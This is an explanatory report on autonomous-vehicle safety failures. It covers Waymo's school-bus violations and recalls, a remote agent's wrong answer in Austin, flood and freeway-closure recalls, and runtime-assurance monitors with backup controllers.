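Stopping still prevents many collisions, as Tandon and colleagues accept. A car that wrongly guesses it can cross a dark junction can kill someone within seconds, while a stationary car usually delays other people by a few minutes. The Cruise car's emergency stop was also the right response. Stopping is usually the better choice for a single car that cannot interpret its surroundings, but the case for it is weaker if hundreds of other cars are stopping for the same reason or an ambulance is trying to get past.

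Smith has argued that a minimal risk condition should have to meet a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as Level 4, the level at which a system must handle its own fallback. Such a standard would rule out some bad stopping places, but it would not have prevented Cruise's pullover, because the software was trying to reach a better place to stop.

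Koopman argues that before a car moves after a collision, it must establish where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. If someone the car was tracking disappears close to its bumper, the safest assumption is that the person is under the car until evidence shows otherwise. Before it stops in traffic, the car needs to determine whether an ambulance could still get past. If it is going to wait for a human, it needs to estimate how long the reply will take and have a plan in case none comes.

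The Cruise car should have waited for a human, while the Waymo cars waited too long. Answering the most urgent requests first would largely remove this apparent conflict. In the example of 100 agents, one becomes free every 0.3 seconds on average, even when the queue is growing. If possible injuries go to the front, a car that has hit someone should reach an agent within about a second, however many cars are waiting at dark signals. The agent must then give the right answer, which agents did not always do when Waymo's cars met stopped school buses. A time limit would help the cars at dark signals. If no reply arrives within, say, a minute, the car could look for a clear place to pull over, provided it has not just hit anything.

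## Waymo and stopped school buses: a software fix and a wrong answer from a remote human

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its red lights flash and a stop arm, a small hinged stop sign, swings out from the driver's side. Texas law, like that of other states, requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on. Waymo blamed a software release and updated its cars. Eight weeks after the last update, one of them stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, Texas, sent a question about the bus to a remote human, received a wrong answer and drove on.

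### Why stopped cars drove on

The federal regulator, NHTSA, began investigating after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident there on 22 September. A driverless Waymo car approached from a side street on the right of a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. According to Claims Journal (2025), Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. That could explain why the car began the manoeuvre, but it then passed the full length of the bus on the side with the stop arm.

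Waymo gave a fuller explanation in December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the road. The features predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's driving software relies heavily on machine learning, but the report does not specify whether the new prediction method used it.

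The cars had evidently recognised the buses, since they slowed or stopped for them. Their prediction was wrong because a bus loading children isn't waiting for anyone to move. The error mattered only because the software prioritised clearing the road over staying stopped. Waymo's update reversed that priority. The company's report doesn't mention correcting the prediction, but changing the priority was probably the better fix, because it should still work if a later release predicts badly. The fix does depend on the car recognising that the bus's signals are on.

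By July 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a safety driver's help and was adding about two million a week. By Waymo's dates, the first known school bus incident came about a week after it widely deployed its August release. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, different software drove the earlier miles, and those miles had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. A long safety record is therefore weaker evidence that a new release is safe than it seems, particularly where a changed component interacts with an old one.

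The main dates come from the recall report and from NHTSA's correspondence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that introduced the behaviour |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo receives 12 citations that it links to the behaviour |
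| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected vehicles |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo plans a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring and doesn't say whether it was the Atlanta incident of the same day. Its 12 citations are fewer than the 19 violations the Austin school district had documented by late November. Some violations may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause.

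None of these events caused a collision. Waymo says its cars' sensors and software for avoiding people kept working as they passed the buses. This reduces the danger, but a child can step out from in front of a bus with very little warning. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

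A separate accident in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows the limits of relying on collision avoidance. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that a Waymo vehicle hit her, although Waymo said it detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. No school bus was involved, but cars are required to stop for school buses because a stationary car does not need to brake in time if a child runs out.

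### How a software recall works

NHTSA does not approve new vehicle systems in advance. As the agency explained to AJC (2025), manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and it investigates possible defects once the vehicles are on the road. A manufacturer that decides to recall a product files a public report that identifies the affected products and describes the defect and remedy. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer then notifies the owners, who usually take their cars to a dealer.

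Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles and had updated the last of them more than three weeks before it filed, so it had no owners to notify and nothing left to repair. The filing still put on record what had gone wrong and when Waymo said it had fixed the problem. That gave NHTSA a statement to check against later incidents.

Two committees inside Waymo made the main decisions. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and began to assess the risk the behaviour posed. The Safety Board decided on the recall almost five weeks later, after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Before that decision, on 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had developed a fix, whether it would file a recall for it, and whether it had stopped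 operating at the times when children travel to and from school.

The Austin school district had asked for that last measure, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo, when announcing the recall, said its recent fixes were sufficient. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. He also asks whether people outside the company should have a role in deciding when to suspend a service. Waymo could perhaps also have returned to the release before August, though that might have brought back faults the newer release had fixed. The Field Safety Committee has the power to restrict where the cars drive, and it did so in a later recall, in 2026, until engineers had found the cause.

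It is hard to establish whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers. The company said in January 2026 that it was confident they performed better around school buses, Carrier Management reported. Koopman roughly estimates that they committed perhaps ten times as many violations. The Austin district has recorded thousands of violations in a single school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each of its cars had encountered, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but nobody collects that figure for ordinary drivers.

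Repeat violations are easier to compare. Koopman cites a reoffending rate of 2 per cent for Austin drivers caught by school bus cameras. All of Waymo's affected cars ran the same software, so one correction should have fixed every car. The district reported five more violations in November after an update, but Waymo did not finish installing the fix until the 17th, so some of those cars may not have had it. Another incident occurred on 1 December, after the installation was complete. The district's police said it showed that the changes had not resolved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

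### The wrong answer in Austin

According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the Austin district had counted about two dozen incidents by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented one, which happened on 12 January.

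At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, with a turning lane but no barrier between the two directions. It was daylight and clear. An empty Waymo car travelling east in the lane nearest the middle of the road was the first vehicle to stop.

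Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

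The January failure differs from the one in the recall report. In the autumn, the car's own prediction led it to drive on when it should have stayed stopped. In January, the car stayed stopped until a human agent wrongly told it that there was no school bus with active signals. The November fix was meant to keep the car stopped for such a bus, so it may have worked as Waymo described and still made no difference.

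The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It has not said why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how confident the software was that the bus's signals were on. Shepardson reports that the passing traffic prompted the car's question, but the NTSB's page gives only the order of events. The board is also examining a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route and another incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. It will probably include safety recommendations, but the NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt them.

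### What the agent had to go on

Waymo's agents answer specific requests from its cars rather than watching them continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. An agent therefore usually joins a scene partway through. The Austin car had been there when the other traffic began to pass, and it may have recorded the bus stopping and its arms swinging out, but the agent may have seen none of that.

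The view may also have been poor. The three westbound vehicles passed between the Waymo car and the bus, and any of them could have briefly blocked the cameras. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so an agent who looked only briefly or saw a still picture could have missed them. Traffic moving freely past the bus might also have suggested that its signals were off. The NTSB has not endorsed any of these possible explanations.

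Two other explanations look less likely. Senator Ed Markey has criticised Waymo for basing about half of its agents in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. A slow connection is also doubtful because Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American agents. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) says the company also tests its agents for colour blindness, but passing that test would not help an agent see a hidden light.

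The agent was asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" was ambiguous. It could mean that the vehicle was some other kind of bus, that the signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. Not being able to see any signals is a reason to wait, but the car could not tell which meaning the agent intended. The NTSB has not said whether the agent could have answered "unsure".

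### Whether one answer should release the stop

Suppose that, before it asks, the car puts the chance that the bus's signals are on at p. Suppose also that agents give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If the car is 95 per cent sure that the signals are on and agents are wrong once in a hundred times, a "No" from the agent still leaves a chance of about 16 per cent that driving on would take the car past a loading bus. If the car had no idea either way (p = 50 per cent), the same answer would reduce the chance to 1 per cent.

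A second "No" from another agent would reduce the 16 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but only if the two agents' errors were independent. If both looked at the same obstructed picture, the second answer would add little, just as the signaller's check did on the Cambrian line.

If the remote human wrongly answers "Yes", the car usually just waits an extra minute or two, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be about to cross. It would be safer to let remote advice make a car more cautious at any time, but to let it end a legally required stop only if the car's own sensor data supports doing so. Otherwise, the car could wait until it detected the arms folding back or the bus driving away. Slow replies stranded many cars in the San Francisco blackout, but they would do little harm here because the bus would normally leave before the reply arrived.

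There have to be exceptions, because a stop arm can jam, or a police officer can wave traffic past a bus that has broken down. Waymo already lets only its US-based Event Response Team move stopped vehicles remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It could also send that team the rare cases in which a bus seems to be stuck.

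Waymo says the car stays in charge. Waymo (2024) compared remote assistance to phoning a friend and said the car did not rely solely on the answer. The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that a car whose sensors contradict an agent's guidance can ask again, or refuse and stay in its safe state. The NTSB reports neither response in Austin. Either the software had little evidence of its own that the signals were on, or it gave the agent's answer too much weight.

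In a letter to Markey, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Waymo also called the questions "a helpful safety redundancy", because cars send them even when they could confidently proceed. The questions do add safety when an agent can stop a car from making a mistake, but in Austin the car was already doing the right thing, and the agent's answer removed that protection. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, says that such agents are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't steer. That seems a fair description of this incident, because whether the car proceeded appears to have depended on the agent.

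NHTSA had already asked about this possibility in an information request on 3 December, almost six weeks before the Austin incident. It told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also demanded video of any remote assistance in the incidents, and documents on how Waymo designs and changes the agents' interface. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

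### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA can open a recall query when a recall may not have worked, to examine whether the remedy was adequate or the recall covered enough vehicles. In October 2026 it opened one into Ford rear-view cameras that reportedly still froze after a software update. On 6 November it opened another, RQ26006, into Waymo's school bus recall. The Waymo query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

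In its opening document, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that most of those it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query replaces the preliminary evaluation of October 2025 and could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

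NHTSA keeps the number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, and doesn't say when its count ended. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and another 50 passed before the query. If the count covers all of that time and only just over half of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate fell by about 80 per cent. If the count ended in mid-January 2026, nine weeks after the fix, the same share would mean the incidents had become no rarer.

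The public figures are not enough to show whether most violations came after the fix. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure was a year old. Austin's own count had risen only to about two dozen by early January 2026. NHTSA found that most did come after the fix, so it must have had reports from later in 2026, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

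Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, whereas Koopman says the reports from Atlanta depended on people noticing the cars. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event in its chronology, which produced no citation, so the company should be able to offer better evidence than a lack of citations.

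The company also said that it favours more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The present procedure deals with one defect and one remedy. NHTSA's information request covered every case in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, whatever the cause, so the later incidents may include failures that the November update was not meant to prevent. If some of them began with a wrong answer from an agent, Waymo will need to change the questions its cars send to agents and the rules for accepting the answers. The recall report mentions neither change.

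## Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. On the same day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing six cases in which cars in Phoenix had driven past closure signs into freeway roadworks. Waymo first responded to both problems by keeping its cars away from places where the problems might recur. In June it updated its software and began sending cars back onto freeways, but in October they started entering closed lanes again.

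### Slowing down for deep water

The San Antonio car was on a road with a 40 mph limit, during what Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) calls extreme weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which does not name the city, the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because any of Waymo's driverless cars might "slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads.

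The car had detected the hazard, so the failure was mainly in its response. Detecting the water sooner would probably have changed little. Interpretation may also have been incomplete, since the software had apparently not determined whether the water was passable. But cameras and lidar mostly register the surface of muddy water rather than the road beneath it, so a car will often have to respond without a depth measurement.

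Slowing down is a sensible response to shallow water, where the main danger is that the tyres lose contact with the road at speed. It does much less in deep water. A car begins to float when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car does, which happens when the water has risen above its underside by

h = m / (ρA)

where m is the car's mass, ρ the density of water and A the area of the underside. For a car of 2,200 kg with an underside of 8 m², h is about 28 cm. If the underside is 17 cm above the road, the car floats in water about 45 cm deep, and its tyres lose much of their grip before that. The car's speed does not appear in the formula.

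Waymo's report gives no cause for the behaviour. It occurred on faster roads, which suggests that the software was weighing the danger of entering the water against the danger of stopping in a lane where other drivers are travelling at 40 mph. Stopping there is dangerous, but slowing sharply carries much of the same risk, and the car still ended up in the water.

### Keeping cars away from floods

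Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. It used weather-based limits and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain (ODD), excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

Restricting the conditions in which cars may drive can protect people before engineers know what went wrong. Waymo applied the new limits to every affected car within hours, whereas engineers would have had to develop and test new driving software. The limits also did not depend on a car's estimate of the water's depth.

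The restrictions depended on somebody predicting where floods would occur. A burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, and a storm can flood a road that has never flooded before. The interim remedy changed where and when the cars drove, but NHTSA's document mentions no change to how they responded to water. A car that met a flood outside the restricted times and places might therefore have responded as before.

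Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), in which the agency required the company to describe the remedy in an amended report. Floods disrupted the service again in November, when several cars got stuck at flooded streets in San Francisco. This may have been a different failure. If the cars stopped before reaching the water, they did what the San Antonio car should have done, but they then needed help or another route.

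### Signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

The closed-lane problem began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Each time, the car failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Crews had planned these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city until it had introduced measures to improve how it tracked and responded to closures.

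On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Each had been driving in the adjacent lane and crossed over between the cones. Freeway cones stand many metres apart, so a car can pass between two of them without coming close to either. To keep the car out, the software has to treat the whole row as a boundary.

Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a human. The 13 entries are a minimum, because the committee also considered "other events" that the report does not describe.

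Waymo gave two causes for the Bay Area entries. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had wrongly put the avoidance of other freeway hazards first, or both. A simplified planner shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose that the software estimates the chance that the next lane is closed at p. It gives a penalty C to driving in a closed lane and a penalty H to staying where it is, perhaps behind a vehicle that is braking hard. It changes lanes if

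pC < H

With C = 100 and H = 20, the car moves over whenever it estimates the chance of a closure at below 20 per cent. Failing to recognise the cones would make p too low, and wrong priorities would make C too low compared with H. Raising C to 1,000 would reduce the threshold to 2 per cent, so the car would stay out of a lane even when the estimated chance of a closure was small. It would also reject some open lanes, including a few that offered the best escape from a crash.

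Waymo's software is certainly more complicated than this, and the company has not said which hazards its cars were avoiding. They may have been avoiding ordinary traffic. A closed lane is often empty for some distance, so a planner that has not detected the closure may rate it the safest lane on the road. Navigation apps appear to have made a similar mistake during the California fires, when they sent drivers down streets that the evacuation had emptied.

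### Why software struggles with roadworks

Roadworks change what driving software normally relies on. Lanes narrow or shift, a shoulder may become a traffic lane, and painted lines may contradict the cones. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) explains that the onboard map may also omit the closure. The paper cites 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, including 742 drivers and passengers, so a car that enters a closed lane endangers its occupants as well as the crew.

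One older method draws a single outline around each group of nearby cones and barriers. If cones stand on both sides of an open lane, the method can enclose them all and mark the road as blocked. This is the opposite of Waymo's error. Engineers cannot simply make the software more likely to treat cones as a closure, because a car that stops on a freeway after mistaking an open lane for a closed one is also in danger.

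Sahu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict lane boundaries, work zone boundaries and a path for the car. They tested it in a simulator on 76 layouts, each in clear weather, fog and storm. The driving score runs to 100 and combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors. On the 211 routes that all the compared systems had completed when the team finalized the comparison, their camera version scored 63.0 and a version with lidar scored 64.4. Two existing systems scored 59.3 and 26.1.

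Even the best system scored well below perfect, and adding lidar helped only slightly. The team designed both the test and the network, and none of the systems was Waymo's. The results are better evidence that roadworks are difficult for current methods than of how often a robotaxi would make a mistake.

### The June software

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Its original recall report, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in outline. The amended version that it sent to NHTSA on 2 July lists the changes, which go well beyond a better detector:

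| Change | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Detect a closure before the car enters it |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Stop the car from using a closed lane to avoid something else |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | Give it more time to stop for workers and machinery |
| Better response to emergency vehicles in a possible construction zone | Make it react properly to police and other crews there |
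| Better identification of planned closures | Keep cars away from closures that somebody knows about in advance |
| More remote assistance after an entry | Help a car that is already inside |

Slowing down is useful because the car can do it before it is certain that a lane is closed. A car that needs about 120 m to stop from 65 mph needs only about 29 m from 30 mph. Waymo has not said how much its cars slow down. The car also has to detect some sign of a closure first, so one that classified the closed lane as an ordinary lane would continue at full speed.

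Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to the amended report. It evidently returned in stages, because *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the robotaxis as only starting to go back on 29 July.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

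The Burlingame incident is much more likely to have happened on 9 November than on 5 November, the date given in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall documents record three entries on 9 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week.

A day after the Burlingame entries, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so crews can remove debris or clear a crash ahead, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

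A traffic break closes a road without cones or signs, and no map can show it in advance. Drivers can tell only from the movement of the patrol cars. Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the amended report, this improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It may never have taken effect on an open stretch of freeway with no roadworks in view.

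### California closes its freeways to driverless Waymos

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their operation on freeways "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The department told KQED that the latest incidents happened even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the entries of 18 May. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the order.

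The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), it had offered freeway rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

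Before lifting the restriction, the department wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Potter reports that the department has set no timetable. Providing this proof is more demanding than completing a software recall. Waymo had installed the June update in every car, and the department now wants evidence that the next correction works.

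Waymo said that the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was pausing freeway rides elsewhere to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It later reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane events that led to the new recall, and called them "largely isolated incidents".

The absence of injuries matters, and it may owe something to the cars' ability to avoid people and vehicles once inside a closure. But 11 entries are too few to establish that entering a closed lane is safe. Suppose that one entry in ten led to a collision. The chance of 11 entries without one would still be

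0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

or nearly one in three. Three of the cars entered the same closure on the same day, so the evidence is weaker than 11 separate trials would provide. The claim that the incidents were isolated is harder to accept, given the 13 entries in the spring.

### Two more recalls on one day

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The first, 26E086, concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

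The second recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car had obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

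The car evidently recognised the signal, but its software probably stopped treating it as valid too soon. An instruction to stop should still apply when a passing lorry hides the person who gave it. Tandon and colleagues, who want driverless cars to obey gestures from police and paramedics, concentrate on recognising the gesture and the person's authority. This collision suggests that a car also needs a rule for when an instruction ends. Waiting for a clear signal to go would be the safer default, though the car would need help if the officer left without giving one.

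| Recall | Filed in 2026 | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | Early May | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Weather limits and map changes on 20 April; final remedy still under development on 11 May |
| 26E035 | 17 June | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | New software in all cars by 29 June |
| 26E086 | 19 November | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing | No freeway driving; final remedy unfinished on 30 November |
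| Hand signals | 19 November | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for manual traffic control | New software in all cars by 6 November |

The totals differ partly because Waymo's fleet grew and partly because the June recall covered only cars with its fifth-generation system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls. That is the June filing's figure, so Rivers' 4,488 is more likely to be right.

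### What the quiet summer could show

The first of the new entries came on or after 1 October, at least 14 weeks after freeway driving began to resume. A rough calculation shows that 14 weeks without a new entry would have proved little about the June software, though by late September it could easily have looked like a success.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026). In the 27 weeks or so before the May suspension, the 13 known entries fell on only three dates. It is better to count dates than cars, because one closure can catch several cars running the same software. Three dates in 27 weeks is one every nine weeks on average. If the update had made no difference and such dates occurred at random, the chance of none in 14 weeks would be

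e^(−14/9) ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. If most freeway driving resumed only at the end of July, the quiet period was about nine weeks and the chance rises to more than one in three. The calculation ignores changes in how many miles the cars drove on freeways, and the "other events" in Waymo's report could make the earlier rate higher. Even so, a few months without an incident was weak evidence that the fix worked.

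The autumn entries also do not prove that the June software had no effect, since it may have kept cars out of many other closures. To measure its effect, Waymo would need to compare the number of closures its cars entered with the number they encountered, before and after the update. The same kind of figure is missing for school buses.

Testing the software on closures would also be quicker than waiting for incidents. If it enters none of 3,000 varied closures, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand. The variety matters as much as the number, because a test built only from past failures would probably have left out the traffic break. Replaying the 13 spring entries would show only whether the software could now handle those sites.

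Waymo says it will continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This is a reasonable way to gather more examples of closures, provided the specialists watch the road more closely than Uber's operator did in Tempe.

### Detectors, limits and closure data

Waymo has used three kinds of safeguard against these hazards, each with a different weakness. A better detector can respond to hazards nobody knew about in advance, such as a crew that has just put out cones. But it can fail without warning, and in San Antonio detecting the water was not enough.

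Narrowing the operational design domain is by far the most dependable guard where the boundary is easy to define. A car's map shows whether a road is a freeway, so a ban on freeways does not require the car to recognise roadworks. Flood risk changes by the hour, so its boundary is harder to define. Both restrictions deprive people of a service and protect only while they are in force. The spring suspension kept cars out of closed freeway lanes, but the underlying problem returned once the cars were back on freeways.

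Advance closure data would have been particularly useful for the six Phoenix entries, because those closures were planned. If a car's route planner lists a ramp as closed, the car can take another route and never reach the sign. The data can still be wrong if a crew starts early, moves to another lane or finishes late. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned closures, but the company has not said whether the Burlingame closure was in its data. Waymo needs better data if the closure was missing, and otherwise needs to find out why the cars still drove in.

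Closure data and a detector work best together because they rely on different evidence. If a fleet encountered 500 closures a night and the detector missed one in a thousand, a car would enter a closed lane about every two nights. If advance data kept cars away from 90 per cent of the closures, and the detector performed equally well on the rest, that would fall to about once every 20 nights. But the remaining closures would probably be harder to detect than average, because short-notice work often has fewer signs.

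Three Waymo cars entered the closure near Burlingame on the same day. If Waymo had quickly detected the first entry and blocked that stretch of road for the rest of its fleet, it might have prevented the other two. Waymo would have needed a way to detect that a car was in a closed lane when the car's own software had not, such as a report from the road crew or a separate check of the car's position against the line of cones.

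## An independent monitor with a backup controller: the aircraft taxiing experiments

Software that drives a car into a closed lane because it missed the cones will usually also fail to report the mistake. Many neural networks attach a confidence score to each answer, but Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a network can give a high confidence score to a badly wrong answer when its input differs from its training data. Engineers can instead add a separate monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when the main system becomes unsafe. Several research groups have tried this on a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway.

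### The simplex architecture

Engineers call this design the simplex architecture. The main controller normally controls the vehicle and may be too complex to verify. At each check, the monitor estimates the vehicle's state (its position, heading and speed) and works out which states the main controller's next command could lead to. If any of those states is one the backup could not handle, a switching rule hands control to the backup. The backup can be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground with a predefined roll and pull-up.

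Aircraft software has to do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that nobody can trace a neural network's source code back to such requirements. With a simplex design, engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the backup. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) describes such run-time assurance as an alternative or addition to assurance at the design stage. This approach helps only if the monitor and backup are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer lists as a potential problem that they may not be.

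To write the rule in symbols, let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe from then on. Let Reach(x, u, T) be every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, a time T away, if it is now in state x and follows command u. The main controller stays in charge only while

Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

If even one reachable state is outside R, the backup takes over immediately, while the vehicle itself is still inside R.

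Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates at b until the next check. The backup then needs a time t to start braking, and it brakes at a. It must take over if the distance to the obstacle is less than

vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)t + (v + bT)²/(2a)

Frequent checks let the main controller keep control for longer. At 20 m/s (45 mph), with b = 2 m/s² and a = 4 m/s², a monitor that checks every half second (t = 0.5 seconds) must switch to the backup controller at 76 m. One that checks every tenth of a second can wait until 63 m, close to the ordinary stopping distance of 60 m.

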